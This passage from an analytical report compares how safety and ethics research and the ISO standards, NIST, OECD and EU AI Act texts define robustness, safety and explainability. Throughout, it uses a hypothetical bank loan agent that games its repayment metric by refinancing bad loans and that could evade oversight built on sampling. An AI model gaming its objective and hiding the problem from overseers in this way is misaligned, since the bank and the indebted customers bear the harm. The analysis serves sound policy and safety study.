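The evidence that these connections are fragile is even weaker. The top 1% of authors (46 of 4,564) appear on 58.0% of the chains between the camps. This share necessarily falls to zero when the 100 best-connected authors are removed, because those 100 include all 46. It also falls to zero in both kinds of randomised network.

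Distances between researchers give a more mixed picture.

| Pairs of authors | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the labels were shuffled, 21.5% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author would be within five steps of each other, so the two camps are somewhat separated. Yet an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety author than of another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between same-camp and cross-camp pairs is no longer statistically significant. The ethics camp seems to consist of many small groups that are about as far from each other as they are from safety researchers.

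Co-authorship also misses contact between people who read, cite and argue with each other without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because a citation may be a passing mention or a criticism. They accept that their results show social separation, not necessarily a lack of influence.

### Papers that discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for influence in the text of papers. The October 2026 version of their study compares the FAccT and AIES papers with 1,780 safety papers, for a total of 3,555. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, whether it agrees or disagrees with them. Integration measures how far a paper treats the two fields' concerns as connected. Scores of 3 or 4 count as high and scores of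 1 or 2 as low, so each paper falls into one of four groups.

| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Number | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

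Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. The totals exclude 19 papers whose full text was not online. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of confrontation include a 2022 paper in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues called worries about loss of control premature.

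These bleak-sounding numbers depend on a strict definition of engagement. Under the instructions given to the language model, using the other field's concepts or methods is not engagement by itself. An ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback, a central method in alignment research, scores 1 if it never discusses safety researchers' views. Most papers in most subjects would probably score 1 for engagement with a neighbouring field, but the study doesn't compare other pairs of fields, such as statistics and economics.

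The two fields share some concerns even where they don't engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted each paper by the risks it addressed and the remedies it proposed, using one list of categories for each field. Among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories applied to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those applied to safety papers came from the ethics list. The wording of the two fields' titles and abstracts has also grown more similar over time. This might be a sign of convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

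The fields engage with each other most often over whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, or training a system to predict which outputs people would prefer, appears in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational papers and 10% of disengaged papers. Some bridging papers use a safety method to answer an ethical question. Confrontational papers often object that people's values are too varied and contested to combine into a single target.

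Robustness is almost absent from this exchange. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers fall under "robustness and adversarial resilience", compared with 20% of disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 bridging papers would be in the category.

The zeros are striking, but they cover less than they seem to. The category comes from the safety list, and the ethics list has its own category for robustness and reliability, which also covers adversarial attacks. One of the researchers, working alone, assigned each paper at most three detailed categories based on its title and abstract, so a bridging paper that discussed adversarial examples only in its main text would not have been counted.

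Even so, the result is relevant to the dispute about vocabulary. Ethics and safety researchers argue in print about alignment and loss of control, where they know they disagree, but they seem hardly ever to argue about robustness. A difference in what they mean by the word could therefore last a long time, because nobody has a reason to bring it up. The difference may also cause little trouble, since the two groups have few occasions to misunderstand each other about robustness.

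### How reliable the scores are

To check the language model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare groups, and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases where the two sides agree and *pₑ* is the share where they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 80% of papers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

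Kappa was initially modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own score if convinced. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The model may well have been right in many of these cases, but the higher figures no longer measure agreement between independent judges.

The check also covered nearly all of the rare papers but only about 3% of the disengaged ones. If the model had missed a serious discussion of the other field in just 2% of the disengaged papers, another 67 papers would be added to the 163. Most papers would still be disengaged, but conclusions about what the rare papers discuss, including the absence of robustness, could change considerably.

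### The distance neither study measures

Both studies count most adversarial work as safety research. Roytburg and Miller, for example, put "adversarial testing" and "jailbreaking" on the same list of safety keywords as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility", a system's tendency to accept correction. Neither study would therefore reveal a lack of contact between adversarial and alignment researchers.

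In Roytburg and Miller's network, only 40% of pairs of safety authors are within seven steps of each other, so the safety camp could contain two or more groups with few ties between them. They took papers from selected conferences and left out preprints and blog posts, so their "safety" authors may include relatively few alignment researchers.

Author lists suggest that the two communities overlap more than their vocabularies do. Wojciech Zaremba co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, and Aleksander Mądry co-wrote the 2017 one. In 2025 they were co-authors of *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a paper on detecting reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. Aleksandar Makelov, another author of the 2017 paper, later worked on mechanistic interpretability. In the other direction, Lauro Langosco, the first author of the CoinRun paper, has also published on backdoors,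 which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

These researchers clearly knew more than one meaning of "robust". But they are few and well known, and some worked at the same companies, so they cannot show what is usual among researchers.

A citation map could measure how far apart adversarial and alignment researchers are if it kept the topics separate. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, searched a map that groups papers by their citations and identified eight clusters relevant to robustness, interpretability and reward learning. One could count how often papers in the reward learning clusters cite those in the robustness clusters, and compare that with how often they cite ethics research.

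### Do the camps supply different policies?

Roytburg and Miller believe that each camp gives policymakers an incomplete view of what AI should be aligned with. For example, they say that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics offers guidance on fairness but does not deal with long-term catastrophic risks, and that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 largely neglected bias and fairness.

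The second example is a poor one, because that report covers bias as well as loss of control. Its authors include Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson, who had both criticised the attention given to speculative risks. They also include Florian Tramèr, known for work on attacks against machine learning, and Stuart Russell, one of the best-known alignment researchers. People from all three communities helped to produce one policy document, and those ties would not appear in a study of conference papers.

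### Who gets the credit for official definitions

One way to see which research reaches policy is to trace the references in a policy document. This is difficult with most documents because they list their references at the end without showing which one supplied a particular phrase, but one glossary makes it easier.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council is a forum where the European Union and the United States coordinate policy. Its *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022) called for shared definitions of key terms, including robustness, safety and interpretability. In May 2023, a group of experts responded with the Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which contains 65 definitions. For most terms, it gives the European side's proposed definition, the American side's, and the final text, with a source for each.

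The following table counts the sources of the final definitions. Many definitions combine sources, so a term can appear in more than one row. Some definitions come from sources outside these groups.

| Source credited for the final definition | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and guides from ISO, IEC or IEEE | 14 | Safety, robustness, supervised learning |
| The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI | 13 | Robustness, reliability, traceability |
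| Research on fairness, or on technology in society | About 11 | Bias, opacity, socio-technical system |
| Work on adversarial machine learning or computer security | 6 | Data poisoning, evasion, resilience |
| The US National Security Commission on AI | 5 | Test, evaluation, verification |
| Alignment research | 0 | |

Standards and official reports dominate the list, as might be expected, since the experts had said they would look for definitions in "widely-recognized documents", including academic literature and official policy papers. None of the three research communities supplied many of the sources. None of the sources for the 11 terms in the third row come from the proceedings of FAccT or AIES, and many of them are older, such as a 1996 article on bias in computer systems by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. A one-page glossary by the journalist Matthew Hutson, printed in *Science*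 in 2017, contributed to four definitions.

Two people who work on alignment appear among the sources, but for other work. The definition of data poisoning draws on a paper about defences against it by Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The entry on classification draws on the standard AI textbook, which Stuart Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. Counting the sources by author would therefore have suggested a link to alignment research, even though none of them was cited for work on that subject.

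The choice of terms is also lopsided. Adversarial machine learning, data poisoning, evasion, attacks in general and red-teaming each have an entry, and four more entries cover kinds of bias and discrimination, but reward hacking and other goal-directed failures have none. The experts left out 41 terms, including "harm", "misuse" and "artificial general intelligence", because lawmakers or other bodies were still defining them. No goal-directed failure is on that list either.

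"Explainability" and "interpretability" also have no entries, although the roadmap had called for one on interpretability. The nearest entry is "opacity", which cites a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell about why people affected by an algorithm's decision cannot tell how it was made. Here the experts chose a source much closer to the concerns of the FAccT community than to those of alignment research.

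### The source that lost

The experts did consider a definition of "safety" from alignment research. The European side proposed it, taking it from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It describes safety as reducing the risk of accidents, which can occur when people "specify the wrong objective function". The American side proposed a definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness, which concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. The final text uses the American proposal and nothing from the European one.

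The European experts took the definition from the 2016 paper indirectly, citing a glossary from an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. A definition from alignment research therefore reached European officials through an ethics project, which doesn't fit well with the idea that alignment and ethics are two camps with no contact between them.

This case counts against the simplest version of the claim about vocabulary, that drafters leave out goal-directed failures because they know only one meaning of a word. These experts had two meanings of "safety" in front of them and chose the one that didn't mention wrong objectives. They must have known they had a choice, though they may not have seen how much it mattered.

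The glossary does not say why the experts used only the ISO definition of "safety". They said they generally looked for definitions on which the two sides could most easily agree, and ISO wording that many countries had already accepted would have been an obvious candidate. They also used the American source alone for several less contentious terms, such as "fault tolerance" and "opacity". But for "robustness" and "accountability", where the American source was also ISO/IEC TS 5723, they combined it with the European text, and they could have done the same for "safety".

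### Experts who cited their own work

The second edition from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council names the six experts who prepared it. Three came from NIST, one from the European Commission, one from the Brussels think tank CEPS, one from InTouchAI.EU, and none from an alignment laboratory.

Three of the six had written sources that the first edition credits:

- Elham Tabassi of NIST was the first author of a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which supplied the definitions of "attack", "evasion" and "resilience".
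- Gry Hasselbalch of InTouchAI.EU wrote a book on data ethics that contributed to "human-centric AI" and "socio-technical system".
- Reva Schwartz of NIST was the first author of a report on bias that contributed to "discrimination".

The group had gained some members between the editions, so some of the six may not have worked on the first. NIST's staff would also have had good reason to cite NIST's publications, whoever wrote them. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people write down the hazards they know. An expert on attacks brought definitions of them, and an expert on bias brought a source on that subject. If the group had included somebody who studied reward hacking, the list might well have had an entry for it.

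A call for outside comments in October and November 2023 drew 34 contributions. The experts then amended 24 definitions and added 13 terms, but left the definitions of "safety" and "robustness" unchanged. Twenty-four of the original 65 terms received no comments, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. With only 34 contributions, the lack of comments could equally mean that few people were paying attention.

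The new edition has some of the vocabulary needed to describe a goal-directed failure. It adds an entry for "loss function", and its entry on reinforcement learning now describes a reward function as an abstract representation of the system's goal. Neither entry mentions that a system might earn the reward without achieving the goal. None of the 13 new definitions cites a paper from alignment research, but the revised entries on adversarial machine learning, data poisoning and evasion all draw on a newer NIST taxonomy of attacks.

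### Definitions that travel without their authors

Officials often copy definitions from each other. Garcia (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, writes that lawmakers reuse legal definitions heavily, and that a badly scoped one can have unintended effects when agencies enforce it.

The word "accountability" shows how this happens. ISO/IEC TS 5723 states that accountability "relates to an allocated responsibility". The American experts proposed this wording for the transatlantic list, and it went into the final text. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, then quoted the same sentence in its *Glossary of Terms* and cited the transatlantic list as a source. A reader who followed that citation would find a diplomatic document, and would have to follow a second citation to reach the standard.

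Other government glossaries rely on standards and official taxonomies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* credits ISO for both "artificial intelligence" and "AI agent". The CDAO, the US defence department's office for data and AI, credits a presidential order and NIST's taxonomy of attacks in its entry on red teams. That taxonomy gives adversarial machine learning an advantage over alignment research, because officials who need to define an attack can cite a government publication. The transatlantic experts had no comparable official taxonomy of goal-directed failures to cite when they were drafting in 2023.

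These chains suggest that the distance between research communities matters less to policy than Roytburg and Miller suppose. The people who write official glossaries rarely cite either FAccT papers or alignment papers. They mostly take their wording from standards bodies, expert groups and one another. A narrow definition could spread widely even if everyone who copied it understood it, and it would spread just as easily if the committee that first adopted it had reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

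## How standards and laws define the three words

Official glossaries borrow many definitions from standards, expert groups and other official documents, so a few texts can have a lot of influence. One way to see what each definition covers is to ask whether an agent that reliably earns a high score while pursuing the wrong goal would fail to meet it.

The bank's loan agent is an agent of this kind. It covers bad loans with new ones so that the records show them as repaid. It would fail a definition that refers to what people intended, because the bank never intended the refinancing, and it would also fail one that refers to a kind of harm it happens to cause.

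### The OECD principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, so that they "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The principle does not define the three adjectives separately. Its wording is closest to their use in adversarial machine learning and ordinary engineering, since misuse and adverse conditions suggest attackers and accidents.

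The 2019 text is too vague to settle whether an agent that quietly builds up bad debt functions appropriately. The bank could argue that it does not, and the agent's supplier could argue that it does, citing the agent's excellent repayment record.

The 2024 revision is more helpful. Under it, people should have mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". That phrase covers the loan agent, because behaviour can be undesired without an attacker, a malfunction or a change in conditions. But the revision covers only ways to stop the agent, which help once somebody has noticed what it is doing.

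Under the OECD's separate principle on explainability, people affected by a system should be able to understand its output and challenge it if it harms them. The FAccT community uses the word in the same sense. The loan agent could satisfy the principle by giving accurate reasons for each refusal.

### Robustness in the ISO standards

ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. They sell most of its documents, so people who have not paid must rely on free previews and on definitions reproduced elsewhere. The committee's working page for comparing its definitions, *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), reproduces those in ISO/IEC 22989, its main AI vocabulary, and in TR 24029-1, an overview of robustness tests for neural networks. A free preview of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023),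 contains that standard's definitions. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers often use other definitions because copyright restricts access to the standards.

Two more definitions are public. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's glossary quotes one from ISO/IEC TS 5723, and a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines the related term "stability".

| Text | What has to stay the same | Under which conditions |
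|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 24029-1 | The system's "level of performance" | "any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | The system's "level of functional correctness" | "any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | The system's "level of performance" | "a variety of circumstances" |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 ("stability") | The output | "specified perturbations on input" |

No system could literally meet the requirement of "any circumstances", since an image classifier cannot recognise anything in a plain grey square. "A variety of circumstances" is too weak, because a few easy tests might satisfy it. The draft of 24029-3 avoids both problems by requiring the tester to specify the changes, and its idea of stability is close to what Szegedy and colleagues expected of image classifiers in 2013. According to a note in TR 24029-1, that document mainly deals with input data, such as a change of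 domain, although its definition also covers hardware failures. Overall, these texts follow adversarial machine learning and research on distribution shift.

The loan agent can meet a requirement to "maintain its level of performance" if performance is judged by the measured task. Suppose the bank measures the share of loans that its records show as repaid. In normal times, this share is 95% for an honest agent and 97% for the agent that refinances bad loans. When the bank tests both on data from a recession, the honest agent's figure falls to 88% because fewer customers can pay. The other agent's figure falls only to 96% because it gives struggling customers new loans, so the agent with the wrong goal is more robust by this definition.

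A better measure would not entirely solve the problem. Tamponi and colleagues quote ISO/IEC 25059, which defines performance as how well a system does its "intended tasks". If the intended task is sound lending, the refinancing agent performs badly both in normal times and in a recession. It still maintains its level of performance, because a robustness test compares a system with its own earlier results. As Tamponi and colleagues describe it, the evaluation starts with a trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions is already known, and that system may already have the wrong goal.

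In the CoinRun case of goal misgeneralisation, the agent performed worse on its intended task when researchers moved the coin. On a generous reading, the ISO definition of robustness therefore covers goal misgeneralisation but not reward hacking.

ISO/IEC 25059 replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", which means providing correct results with the precision needed. The refinancing agent would fail on this definition only if somebody had decided that a refinancing loan was an incorrect result. In practice, the tester needs a set of right answers. TR 24029-1 lists measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, which compare a system's outputs with those answers. If the answers come from the bank's repayment records, the refinancing trick looks correct.

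The text explaining the definition may contain an exception. The circumstances it lists include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid data, and also "the proper operation of the system as intended by its developers". That last item is odd in a list of things that might disturb a system. A tester could take it to mean that a robust system has to keep doing what its developers wanted, in which case the loan agent would fail. But the wording is awkward, and the preview gives no way to test for it. ISO has since circulated a draft second edition that will replace the 2023 text.

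### Where the standards mention intentions

Other terms express the idea of intended behaviour more clearly. ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The loan agent behaves consistently, but not as the bank intended, so it is not reliable in this sense. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's glossary similarly defines a reliable system as one that behaves as expected, even on inputs unlike those in its training and tests.

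The agent would also fail validation, which ISO/IEC 22989 defines as confirming that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A note in TR 24028, another of the committee's documents, sums up validation as "The right system was built". This is close to the question listed under validity in the 2015 research priorities, which treated validity as part of robustness.

ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness one part of reliability, so a company that tests only for robustness tests only part of reliability. The loan agent would fail the full definition. The committee clearly had words for this problem, which is some evidence against the claim that a narrow vocabulary kept drafters from seeing it. Still, the definitions don't make the problem easy to find. To check for intended behaviour, somebody has to write down the intention completely enough to compare it with what the system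 does, and many alignment researchers think this is the hard part.

ISO/IEC 22989 calls a system autonomous if it can modify its "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The standard lists this as the highest level on a scale of automation, not as a kind of failure. The loan agent is not autonomous in this sense, because it has pursued the same wrong goal from the start.

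### Safety and explainability in the ISO standards

BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the British edition of ISO/IEC 22989, has a section on trustworthiness with headings for robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness, but none for safety. These headings appear in the table of contents in the standard's free preview.

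Two of the joint committee's other documents define safety differently. TR 24028 uses the engineers' definition, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". TR 29119-11, a guide to testing AI, defines it as the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A delivery robot might work well on dry pavements but skid into people on ice. If its makers defined the conditions as dry weather, it could count as safe under the testing guide, but it would still be unsafe under TR 24028 if the risk on ice was intolerable.

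Neither definition mentions a system's goal. An agent with the wrong goal fails to meet them only if it causes a kind of harm they cover. An agent that controlled a chemical plant might easily do so. The loan agent would fail only if the bank's losses counted as damage to property, which is a strained reading. The phrase "defined conditions" creates another gap, because an agent may pursue the intended goal under those conditions and a different one elsewhere.

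ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a system's ability to express the "important factors" behind its results in a way people can understand. According to a note in the standard, the explanation is meant to answer "Why?" without arguing that the decision was the best one. This definition fits the FAccT community's concern with reasons for decisions. The loan agent can meet it by truthfully reporting that an applicant's income was too low.

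A newer technical specification, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), is broader. It describes ways to meet different people's aims in explaining a system's behaviours, outputs and results. According to a summary, these people include users, developers, auditors, regulators and the subjects of decisions. An auditor could reasonably aim to find out which goal the loan agent pursues, so TS 6254 can cover the alignment researchers' question. However, it offers guidance on methods and does not require anyone to find out a system's goals.

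### NIST's framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its list of what makes AI trustworthy covers validity, reliability, safety, security, resilience, accountability, transparency, explainability, interpretability, privacy and fairness. The framework discusses robustness as part of validity and reliability, without giving it a separate heading.

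NIST takes its definitions of robustness and safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, but adds that a robust system should also minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. This addition is closer to the concern about goal misgeneralisation, since a skilled agent with the wrong goal may do more damage in a new setting than one that stops working. It does not cover the loan agent, which causes harm in the setting it was built for.

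NIST's definition of explainability is much closer than ISO's to the alignment researchers' meaning. Its framework defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". A complete representation would show whether the loan agent predicts repayment or looks for ways to get loans marked as repaid. But the framework only suggests describing how a system works in terms suited to the user's role and knowledge, so a few paragraphs for loan officers might be enough.

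The standards also define explainability and interpretability differently. In NIST's framework, explainability covers how a system made a decision, and interpretability covers why it made the decision and what the output means. ISO/IEC 22989 uses "explainability" for the why, and ISO's testing guide uses "interpretability" for understanding how the underlying technology works. An auditor who asked the bank for "interpretability" could therefore expect an account of the technology if they followed the ISO guide, or an account of what the agent's recommendations mean if they followed NIST's framework.

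NIST does cover wrong goals in its advice on managing risk. It recommends that organisations have ways to override or switch off systems whose "performance or outcomes" are inconsistent with their intended use. The word "outcomes" makes this apply to the loan agent, whose performance looks excellent while its outcomes are bad. Like the OECD's 2024 text, the recommendation depends on somebody noticing the problem first.

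### Robustness and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these texts that is law. It builds on the work of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had a very broad idea of robustness. The group wanted systems to be both socially and technically robust because AI can cause unintentional harm even when intentions are good. The same idea appears in the transatlantic glossary, where the final definition gives the purpose of robustness as ensuring that "no unintentional harm can occur". The loan agent would not meet this definition because it causes harm that nobody intended.

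Article 15 of the Act is narrower. It requires high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, which is engineering language. The provisions on attackers use terms from adversarial machine learning, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The Article also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs might influence their future inputs.

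Article 15 does not mention reward hacking or any other goal-directed failure. The loan agent makes no error by the measure it was trained on, though one could call its objective a fault. The rule about feedback nearly covers the refinancing trick, since the agent's new loans change the records that later determine its score. But that rule applies to biased outputs in systems that continue to learn, so it would not cover the agent if the supplier finished training it before selling it.

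One article of the Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose", and another requires tests to ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently for that purpose. If the purpose is to help the bank lend soundly, the loan agent fails, however good its repayment record looks. This is probably the strongest basis in the Act for objecting to an agent with the wrong goal.

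Its weakness is that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, specifies the intended purpose. A regulator can compare the loan agent's behaviour with its purpose if the instructions give that purpose as "supporting sound lending decisions", but if they give it as "maximising the recorded repayment rate", the agent achieves its purpose perfectly. The definition may encourage providers to describe their systems in narrow, measurable terms, which are easier to satisfy.

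Two other articles concern explanation. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 86, a person harmed by certain decisions based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

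Article 86 of the EU AI Act is written for people like the refused loan applicant in FAccT research. Article 13 is written for the bank's staff, who need to know what a recommendation means and when to distrust it. Neither article requires anyone to examine the system's internal computations to find out its goal.

### Whether human oversight would catch the agent

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to monitor it for anomalies and "unexpected performance", disregard or override its output, and stop it. Unlike the definition of robustness, these requirements apply whatever caused the problem, so an overseer who discovers the refinancing trick can switch off the agent.

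It is hard to discover because the agent's repayment figures are good, so an overseer who watches them will see no anomaly. Suppose the overseer also reads 20 randomly chosen loan files, and 3% of all loans are refinancing loans of this kind. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Even then, one refinancing loan looks like an ordinary bank product, so the overseer would need to see several and connect them. It would be more effective to check how many "repaid" loans customers had repaid with money from the same bank, but somebody would have to think of that check.

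ISO's standards on control have the same limit. ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as a property that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how a system functions, and ISO/IEC 25059 adds that the intervention should be timely. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, develops the idea for automated systems. ISO charges for the full text, but according to the public description, it covers how people observe a system's state and how control passes from the system to a person.

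The loan agent meets these definitions of controllability if its off switch works. A system that resisted attempts to stop it would fail, so the definitions cover one of the alignment researchers' main worries and one of the abilities required for loss of control. But they address only the response to a wrong goal, so a company could meet them without checking whether its system has one.

### Whether risk management would catch it

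Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. This could cover reward hacking, even though the Act does not name it. Reward hacking has been a standard research topic since 2016, so a provider of a system trained with rewards would have trouble arguing in 2026 that it was unforeseeable.

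However, the duty covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which exclude the bank's own losses. Harm to customers who go further into debt with each new loan is more likely to count, but a regulator would have to argue that it does. A goal-directed failure that cost only money, or that distorted a company's internal reports, could fall outside Article 9.

The duty also depends on which risks the provider thinks of. A team that knows about attacks and discrimination will list those, and may sincerely write a long risk assessment that leaves out the refinancing trick. The standard that explains how to carry out Article 9 could help a lot by listing hazards to consider, so that people who had never heard of reward hacking would be prompted to check for it. One ISO document already contains part of such a list.

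### The ISO report that names reward hacking

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety, defines safety and harm in the usual engineering way, but it also discusses goal-directed failures, with one clause on reward hacking and another on safe exploration. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

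The clause describes reward hacking as AI technology finding a way to "game" its reward function. The resulting solution may be mathematically better but still dangerous if it violates people's assumptions about the real world. In the report's example, a camera system is rewarded for detecting people. It learns to follow those it has already found, which earns a steady reward, and may miss critical events elsewhere.

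The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition suggests two remedies. The developer can add an independent system that checks whether the main system has earned its reward and learns to counter its ways of gaming it. For the loan agent, a second program would check where the repayment money came from. Alternatively, the developer can train a separate reward function based only on the desired outcome. Both could help, but the checking program needs a correct objective of its own, and the separate reward function depends on how well someone has described the desired outcome.

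Safe exploration concerns systems that learn by trying things out. Such a system may do damage while it learns, but if developers forbid dangerous actions during training, it learns less about what makes them dangerous. The report's example is a program that controls an industrial process and tries random settings to see what happens. This is dangerous if nobody has properly disconnected the program from the real process.

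The report also has a clause on data drift, its term for input data moving away from the training data. Together with reward hacking and safe exploration, this accounts for three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The other two, negative side effects and scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort), have no heading in the contents. The report does discuss human supervisors, though, and warns that they sometimes fail to reduce risk and can add to it. For example, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road may take over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going too slowly.

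Verification means checking a system against its specification, but the report notes that in machine learning the choice of training data and loss function replaces a written specification. If the objective is wrong, there may be no separate document that shows it. A note adds that convergence, the point at which further training no longer changes a model much, does not guarantee a good product. Its example is reward hacking, where the model does exactly what it was built to do, which is maximise its reward.

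The report would also keep some systems out of safety-critical work even if nobody had made any finding about their goals. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can establish the properties that safety requires. For Class III, the hardest, it states that no known set of methods reduces risk enough if the technology forms part of a safety function or could affect one. An agent whose behaviour nobody could verify would belong in this class. The report also notes that if people could extract a complete and understandable account of a model's behaviour, they could in theory treat the model as Class I and apply existing safety standards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to achieve something very close to this.

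TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. It concerns equipment such as vehicles and factory machines, so it would not normally apply to a bank. Its clause on reward hacking is one paragraph long, while its discussion of adversarial attacks fills more than a page.

Still, TR 5469 is an important counterexample, because it discusses reward hacking despite using a narrow, ordinary engineering definition of safety. It comes from the same field of standards as the narrow definitions of robustness. The Act has exceptions too, but they are outside these articles. Recital 110 and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models mention loss of control.

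### Robustness duties that nobody can yet apply

Tamponi and colleagues make the more basic criticism that providers cannot tell what Article 15 requires. It sets general objectives for robustness without giving parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds, and according to the Act itself, methods of measurement are still lacking. TR 24029-1, which Europe has adopted, gives only a generic overview and covers only neural networks.

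Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify which kind of robustness test a provider should use. Two programs that look for disease in medical images illustrate the problem. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer, against six kinds of adversarial attack. Another team trained a program to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams could call their work a robustness test, but a program might pass one test and fail the other.

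Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that set out shared terms and principles, and more specific standards for each field of use. Each field would have a list of likely disturbances and a public collection of tests that providers could add to. The European Commission's research centre instead wants a small number of general requirements that are clear and prescriptive enough to apply to particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document can be both that general and that prescriptive, and their medical examples suggest they are right.

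More precise rules would not necessarily help with wrong goals. A detailed list of disturbances could include the kind of change that exposed the CoinRun agent, such as separating the intended goal from whatever always accompanied it in training. But the list could also consist entirely of blurred images and misspelled words. A precise standard might then cover less than the vague law, because a regulator can now argue that a wrong objective is a "fault". Once a harmonised standard lists the required tests, a provider that passes them has the presumption of conformity.

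### Where the European standards stand in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, accepted the Commission's request for standards in May 2023. Their joint committee, JTC 21, was due to finish by 30 April 2025. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the request has separate items for record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu also invites experts in robustness to join the committee, so alignment researchers could in principle have applied.

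By autumn 2025 the work was so late that the organisations changed their procedures. They stopped registering new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that they also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the vote at the public enquiry stage was positive, and asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts. A month later, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) described a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. These measures save time but give newcomers fewer chances to raise unfamiliar concerns.

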